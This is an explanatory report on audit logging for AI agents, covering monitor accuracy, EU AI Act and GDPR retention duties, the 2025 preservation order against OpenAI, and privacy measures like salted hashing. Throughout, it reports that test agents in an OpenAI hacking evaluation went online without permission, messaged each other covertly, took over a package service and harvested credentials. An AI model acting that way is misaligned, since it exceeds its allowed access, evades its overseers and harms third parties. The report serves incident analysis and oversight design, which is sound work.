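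OpenAI has tested a model that reviews an agent's tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July transcripts that OpenAI tested it on. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for this model or for its chain-of-thought monitor.

A company can measure the accuracy of its AI reader by planting known cases. If it adds 20 transcripts with falsified tool calls and the reader finds 15, the reader probably misses about a quarter of similar falsifications. Staff should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the reader did not flag. If they read 300 and find no falsified tool calls, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain any. With 10,000 runs a day, this could still mean almost 100 missed cases daily.

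### When the model refuses to read the evidence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models hosted by their developers. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not tell a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Hugging Face did not name the models.

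Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run. It used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

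Hugging Face estimated the speed itself and did not publish a test of the model's accuracy. But a person spending one minute on each of the roughly 6,280 clusters of actions in the summary quoted by Schneier would need more than 100 hours. According to SANS, the logs were also cluttered with the agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Recording more text gave the responders more false leads to rule out.

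Wijk and colleagues had the same problem while working on OpenAI's premises. Safeguards against hacking interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. They call this access crucial to their work.

CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* describes the argument that followed. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, agreed that US safeguards were creating an opening for competitors, but he wanted to give suitable users controlled access rather than remove the safeguards. OpenAI did something like this when it admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack.

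Trusted access helps only if the company has it before the emergency, and the provider could still block a request or suffer an outage. SANS argues that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model the company has already tested. Hugging Face also recommends having a capable model ready on one's own infrastructure, but stresses that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A company that follows this advice has to pay for or reserve suitable hardware, and should rehearse with realistic attack logs, because a model that summarises office documents well may refuse to analyse malicious code or may misread it.

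### Does more logging always help?

The best argument for logging more is that storage is cheap and nobody can record an event after it has happened. OpenAI was able to review millions of old runs only because it had kept them, although hardly anyone had looked at them at the time.

But more logging would probably not have stopped the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Each of the main signals needed a different response:

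| Signal | What OpenAI already knew | What was more likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission | Telling the people responsible for incident response |
| June 27 | Responders traced a port sweep to ExploitGym and saw the message board | A rule to pause the test, and a search for earlier sightings |
| July 5 | Responders found that someone had taken over the package service | Reading the messages before restarting the tests |

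More detailed logs, with a plain statement of the agents' intentions for example, might have made the danger clearer on June 27. But the agents were already writing their plans in their chains of thought, and someone would still have had to read the logs. A searchable list of past incidents would have cost almost nothing and might have helped the responders connect their discovery to the one in May.

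More logging can make detection worse if every new source of data also produces alerts. Suppose staff can check 100 alerts a day and receive 100, two of them real. The company then adds a telemetry feed that produces another 400 alerts a day, one of them real. If staff now choose 100 of the 500 at random, they will find an average of 0.6 real alerts a day instead of two. The company can avoid this by storing the new feed immediately but letting it raise alerts only after someone has measured how many would be false.

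## What do full logs expose, and what must by law be kept or deleted?

Storing every message costs little, but the messages can harm the people they mention if the wrong person reads them. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to reschedule meetings that clash with her hospital appointments. The agent logs in to the calendar service with an access key, searches her mailbox, and opens an email from a colleague who needs the same week off for his divorce. Before it moves six meetings, the agent infers in its chain of thought that she probably has cancer, based on the name of the hospital department.

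A metadata-level log shows only that an agent moved six meetings for her. A content-level log also holds the colleague's email and perhaps the access key. A forensic-level log adds the guess about cancer, although she never told anyone at work that she was ill.

### Who is exposed?

The worker knows that she is using an agent, but her colleague probably doesn't know that an agent read his email, let alone that a copy of it is now in a log.

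The guess about her illness is a problem even if it is wrong. Birkholz and colleagues warn that recorded reasoning may contain inferences about people's health or political opinions, which EU law protects more strictly than most personal data. If she asks for a correction, the company can add a note that the inference was false, but it can't edit the entry itself, because an investigator needs to know what the model wrote.

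Anyone who finds an access key in a log can use it until someone revokes it. Surapani and colleagues call a complete log a high-value target because it may combine the task, the reasoning, personal data and details of what each credential allows. The July agents collected credentials wherever they could read them, so access to a log store would have helped them considerably.

An agent's logs also expose employees, because they show who gave the agent work, when, and how often each person overruled it. Responders are especially exposed, since the log of an emergency contains every command they typed under pressure, including their mistakes. In Germany, a works council normally has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

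Logs can expose private information even when they leave out the text of messages. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an observer can learn a lot from session identifiers, tool names, times and token counts. If every Tuesday an employee's agent calls a tool for booking addiction counselling, the metadata reveals nearly as much as the messages would.

### Chain of thought as a trade secret

Model developers have a commercial reason to keep reasoning out of their customers' logs. A competitor can train its own model on that reasoning, which is cheaper than developing the same ability independently. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

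Customers of such models often receive only a summary of the reasoning, or an encrypted block that only the developer can read. An audit then depends on the developer's cooperation, as Birkholz and colleagues say. A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning because another model may have written it and left out something important.

Commercial secrecy is a good reason to restrict who reads the reasoning, but it does little to justify deleting it. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read the raw chains of thought on its own premises, and a developer could offer other investigators the same arrangement if it kept the text long enough for them to request access.

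### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets record-keeping rules for high-risk AI systems. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The lifetime requirement does not set how long anyone must keep the logs.

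Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the level of detail depends on the system's intended purpose. The article doesn't mention chain of thought, so a provider could probably comply without recording it.

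activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the duty of providers to keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The duty covers only logs under the providers' control, and other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can override the minimum. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

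The duty to keep logs covers only those under a company's control. With an agent, one company may hold the harness's records and another the model's, so each could comply and still leave an investigator without a complete account. A deployer should therefore specify in the contract which party keeps the model's full input and output.

Keeping logs for six months would have covered the 90 days between the first known file from an agent and the alert of July 19. Other rules require longer. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the payment card industry's standard requires 12 months, with three months immediately accessible, and US federal cloud services must keep logs for 12 months plus another 18 in slower storage. They recommend keeping agents' conversations for at least 12 months to satisfy most of these rules. But a rule that requires keeping an audit log for 12 months may not require keeping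 every message in it for that long, and a company that keeps them all may hold far more personal data than the law requires.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

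A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider first, and then the authorities and any importer or distributor. According to appliedAI Institute, the Article 73 duties fall on the deployer if it cannot reach the provider. The deployer needs its own copy of the evidence because it may have to explain the incident without the provider's help.

Article 73 also bars the provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has informed the authorities first. Retraining a faulty agent to see whether the fault disappears could break this rule. The rule probably allows an emergency stop, since stopping a system to prevent harm is not an investigation, but responders would be wise to copy the system first if they can.

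### Later dates, and many agents outside the rules

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The original general date was 2 August 2026.

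Article 73 is in a separate chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This will cause arguments about agents, because a harness can switch to a much more capable model overnight under the same product name.

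Many agents will remain outside the high-risk rules. Surapani and colleagues stress that using an agent in a listed field is not enough to make it high-risk. The law exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work without materially influencing a decision, but never those that profile people. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that orders office headsets would not. Article 19 would therefore not require a six-month log for the headset agent, though the company using it could still want one.

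### Are tests before release exempt?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July attack probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules because the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased. Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers to report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models, applies to models already on the market.

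The gap is serious because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones. He adds that the public knows about the July attack only because two companies chose to disclose it.

There are three possible objections to his reading. The first is that the agents reached real companies' systems, and Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. This objection is weak because the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for the agents to reach Hugging Face.

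A better objection is that about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market, Article 55 could apply to those agents' part in the attack. It would be odd, though, if the company had to report only what those agents did.

The third objection rests on the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed. Signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, which seems to include testing. But a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the law, so Küsters is right to ask the Commission to clarify how companies should report such incidents.

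Article 2(8) exempts testers only from the AI Act. Data protection law still applies if a test involves personal data, and an organisation that agents break into has its own duties to report the breach.

### The draft standard on AI logging

A company that wants more guidance than Article 12 offers can look to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, but the standard was still unfinished in mid-2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had reached the final-draft stage. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public comment. The German standards body DIN lists the international standard for adoption in Germany and Europe on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

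The European companion matters more legally. Once the EU has formally accepted it, providers that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding parts of the AI Act. Until then, a supplier's claim of "ISO 24970 compliance" can mean at most compliance with a draft.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the earlier draft, which has three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight, which includes interventions by users and operators. Human overrides therefore belong in the log. The log should also show how the system handled errors, including retries and escalation, and include user identifiers only where privacy permits.

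The draft does not prescribe a fixed format, so two systems could follow it and still produce logs that are hard to compare. It calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs. It also says logs should be stored long-term only if they are required for legal or regulatory purposes, so a company could not use it to justify keeping every log forever.

### What the GDPR limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about identifiable people in the EU. Its data-minimisation rule allows a company to process only the personal data that its purpose requires, and its storage-limitation rule allows the company to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The chance that data might be useful one day is therefore not enough to justify collecting or keeping it.

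A company therefore has to explain why each part of its log is necessary. It needs the agent's identity and the payee to find out which agent made a payment, but not the colleague's email about his divorce. It does need an email to find out whether an instruction planted in it misled the agent, but nobody knows beforehand which emails will contain such instructions.

The GDPR can permit full logging, because it allows companies to process personal data for a legitimate interest if the processing is necessary and the interests of the people affected do not outweigh it. The recitals, which help to interpret the law, list network and information security as such an interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The operator of an agent that can empty a bank account has a stronger case for full logs than the operator of one that suggests meeting times.

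People can ask a company to erase their data when the company no longer needs it or when they successfully object to its use. Exceptions include data that EU or national law requires the company to keep and data needed for legal claims. If the worker asks the company to erase everything about her hospital appointments, it may have to delete the messages but keep the record that an agent moved six meetings.

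The AI Act and the GDPR conflict less than they appear to. The AI Act requires event logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but what they must contain depends mostly on their purpose, and data protection law overrides the minimum period. Birkholz and colleagues suggest storing personal data apart from the audit metadata and deleting it automatically once the required period ends. The difficult cases are those where the metadata is itself sensitive, as with the counselling tool.

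The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that these were part of the same package as the AI Omnibus, but that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them when the Omnibus entered into force.

### How long can an emergency justify fuller logging?

The GDPR still applies in an emergency, but an emergency can change which data it is necessary to store. On an ordinary day, the company whose three agents paid some invoices twice may have no good reason to store the agents' full reasoning about every supplier. Once Lee has declared an emergency at 14:00, that reasoning could explain the duplicate payments and help prevent more of them.

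The emergency justifies extra logging only for agents that the problem might affect, which are the three payment agents and others that share their accounts or services. The personnel department's agent is excluded unless there is some sign of a connection. Lee's declaration should also state which extra data the company will collect and why. The company should already have assessed the privacy risks of emergency logging and told its staff and suppliers about it, since nobody will have time to do so at 14:00.

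The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for collecting the extra data. The company should stop when the data no longer help to contain or explain the incident. In the example, agents 1 and 2 resumed work at 15:30. A few more days of detailed logging could be reasonable to check the repair, but six months would be hard to justify if nothing else had gone wrong.

The company can keep records after it stops collecting new ones. It may need them until the investigation ends or the deadline for a supplier to sue has passed. It should review them at fixed intervals, perhaps every 30 days, and delete any that turn out to be irrelevant. A claim about agent 3's payment of £1,900 justifies keeping the records of that payment, but not every message from the same afternoon.

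The purpose for which a company records data also limits how it can use that data later. If the company recorded Singh's commands to reconstruct the emergency, it can't freely use them later to rate how fast she types. Staff who expect such uses will look for ways to work outside the recorded system, which will leave the log incomplete in the next emergency.

### The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI

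A court can order a company to keep data that the company has promised its users it will delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until the court issued a new order. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI had normally removed deleted chats within 30 days.

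The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as customers using OpenAI's ordinary programming interface (API), including companies running agents. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their content.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people uninvolved in the lawsuit, and that the publishers were only speculating about who deleted chats. It kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. One user tried to join the case, calling the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang denied the request because the order required a private company to retain data for a lawsuit, not to disclose it. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

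Wang's distinction between retaining and disclosing is legally important, but a chat kept after its user deleted it can still be stolen or become subject to another demand. The people affected also had little chance to argue their side, because the dispute was between OpenAI and the publishers.

The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve deleted chats, and Wang approved the agreement in October. The duty no longer covered chats deleted after September 26, 2025, 136 days after the order. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, and the publishers could ask it to continue preserving data from certain accounts. OpenAI therefore kept chats deleted in the summer of 2025 beyond the 30 days within which it had promised to delete them.

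The dispute over users' chats continued after the preservation order ended. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order.

A company that keeps full agent logs for safety investigations should expect similar demands in disputes unrelated to safety. It can ask the court for a narrower hold, such as a random sample or only the relevant accounts, but it cannot promise users that no court will override its deletion schedule. The only records safe from such an order are those it never made and those it deleted before it had a duty to preserve them.

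### What model providers keep

A company's deletion schedule does not control the copies held by its model provider. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's standard API terms allowed it to keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic normally deleted API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but could keep content that violated its usage policy for up to two years. Google kept prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days for abuse monitoring. All three made exceptions for legal duties.

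These terms change over time and vary by product and contract, so the company should save a copy of the terms that applied in each period. If an investigator arrives on day 40, Google might still have the text under the standard terms, but OpenAI would normally have deleted it.

Some business customers can get zero-retention terms, usually after approval. Under these terms, the provider does not keep content after answering a request, except for certain features and for legal or safety reasons. Such terms would have kept an API customer's data out of the 2025 order. After an incident, however, a customer that hasn't stored the model's inputs and outputs can't get them from the provider.

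OpenAI can give zero-retention customers the model's reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer sends back with the next request. Only OpenAI can decrypt the block, and it does not keep a copy, so the block is useful as evidence only if the customer saves it and OpenAI keeps the key and agrees to decrypt it. A company that depends on such evidence should get that agreement in advance.

### Ways to limit the exposure

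Redacting sensitive text before it reaches the log is the safest method when it works, because nobody can steal or demand text that was never logged. But if agents handle 5,000 passwords and keys a day, a filter that catches 99% of them still lets 50 into the log every day. Filters are even worse at recognising phrases that identify a person without naming them, such as "the finance director who is off sick".

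Redaction can also permanently remove evidence. If it replaces every key with "[removed]", an investigator cannot tell whether two agents used the same stolen key. Labeling each key consistently, for example as "key 7", would show the match without revealing the key.

Encrypting sensitive fields with separate keys lets the company store the full text and show each reader only part of it. An accountant could decrypt the amounts, for example, but not the medical details. The weak point is where the company stores the keys. If OpenAI had kept log keys in the cloud store that agents read on July 19, the agents would have had those too. Encrypted fields are also hard to search, so staff may be tempted to make a decrypted copy.

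A company can delete encrypted data by destroying the key. This is useful for backups and for write-once storage, where nobody can remove the text itself. If the recorder computed its hash chain from the encrypted text, the chain remains valid after the deletion. The deletion fails if a copy of the key or of the decrypted text survives anywhere. The recorder also needs a separate key for each person or each document, because with one key per run, erasing the colleague's email would erase the worker's request as well.

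A preservation hold must therefore cover the keys too. If a scheduled job destroys the key after the company stops deleting the logs, the company will have preserved only unreadable text. An agent that gains control of the key store could destroy the evidence in the same way.

A log can also hold fingerprints instead of the content, but a plain fingerprint is easy to reverse when there are few possible contents. British mobile numbers start with 07 and have nine more digits, so there are at most a billion of them. A computer that calculates a billion fingerprints per second could try them all in one second and find the number that produced any fingerprint.

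The remedy is a salt, a random value that the recorder adds before it computes the fingerprint:

*f* = *H*(*s* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the phone number, *s* is the salt and *H* is the hash function. If the salt is stored beside the fingerprint, an attacker who copies the log still needs only a second per number. The salt must therefore be secret as well as random. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. Destroying the salt later makes the fingerprint useless, which can serve as deletion.

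The recorder must also use either one salt for all records or a new salt for each. If it uses one salt, the same phone number always has the same fingerprint, so an investigator or a thief can see that two agents called the same person. Nobody can see this without the salts if each record has a new one.

Under two-person access, no one can open the text alone. The company can enforce this by splitting the key into parts, so that one part reveals nothing. Two-person access protects against a curious or bribed employee, but not against two who cooperate, or a second person who approves every request without reading it. It can also delay an emergency response. If the key needs two particular people and each has an 80% chance of being reachable at night, the chance of reaching both is only 64%. If any two of five such people can open the text, the chance of reaching enough of them is 1 − 0.2⁵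 − 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or about 99.3%, assuming that they don't miss the call for a shared reason.

An access log, which records who reads the audit log, discourages snooping and helps to establish what a thief or an insider saw. When authorities get access, Birkholz and colleagues want it to record who read which records, when and on what legal basis, and what the company disclosed. They note that the access log may contain personal data and need protection too. An access log does not block anyone from reading, and it is of little use unless someone checks it. A model that scans 10,000 runs a day produces 10,000 entries, so a manager's look at one employee's messages is easy to miss. The company should therefore record automated and human reading separately.

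### Full logging at all times, or only after an alert?

The main reason to record everything at all times is that fuller logging that starts only after an alert misses whatever happened before it. Küsters doubts that alerts will come in time, because monitors have to pick out a few relevant passages among millions of runs. He distinguishes between recognising misconduct in a transcript afterwards and raising an alarm while it happens. If recognising it afterwards is much easier, a company should already have the transcript when it learns what to look for.

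Lawyers writing on Mondaq about the July attack advise companies to check whether their logs could reconstruct an agent's actions from prompt to outcome, and whether they distinguish agents' actions from people's. They expect regulators, litigants and insurers to ask. A company that logs content only after an alert would have no good answer about a harmful decision that triggered no alert.

A permanent store of full logs creates a risk every day, even if no incident ever happens. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, keeps logs for 90 days, and gets 105 alerts a day, each about a different run. An intruder who copies the store gets the text of 900,000 runs if the company logs every run in full, but 9,450 if it records content only for runs with an alert. Full logging therefore puts the users and third parties in the other 890,550 runs at risk, and most of them gain nothing from the log.

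Supporters of full logging can answer that the company could encrypt the logs, require two people to open them and delete them after a few weeks. These measures greatly reduce the risk of theft and snooping. They help less against a court order, because the company has the keys and a judge can stop the deletion, as the 2025 case showed.

The case for keeping full logs only after escalation also draws on the GDPR. Most runs are harmless, so the company can hardly claim to need the text of each one, and people may stop asking an agent for help with personal matters if they know that it records everything. The best reply is that necessity should be judged for the safeguard as a whole, not for each record. A shop cannot know in advance which hour of camera footage will show a theft, so it may be allowed to record all day if it deletes the footage soon. The same reasoning can justify keeping full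 agent logs for a short time, but it becomes weaker with each month the company keeps them.

OpenAI's quick detection of the September escape also weakens the claim that alerts come too late. But its monitors could read the reasoning only because something was recording it. A company can monitor everything as it happens and store only what is flagged, which protects privacy much better than permanent storage. The monitor then has to detect misconduct the first time, because unflagged transcripts aren't kept for later review.

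Much of the disagreement arises because people have different agents in mind. The July agents were taking a hacking test in what was supposed to be a closed environment. Full logging was easy to justify because the danger was high and the routine transcripts should have contained little about private individuals. An agent that answers patients' messages handles intimate information all day, but may be able to do little more than book appointments. The July attack is therefore strong evidence for keeping permanent full logs in tests of dangerous abilities, but much weaker evidence for keeping them in a doctor's surgery.
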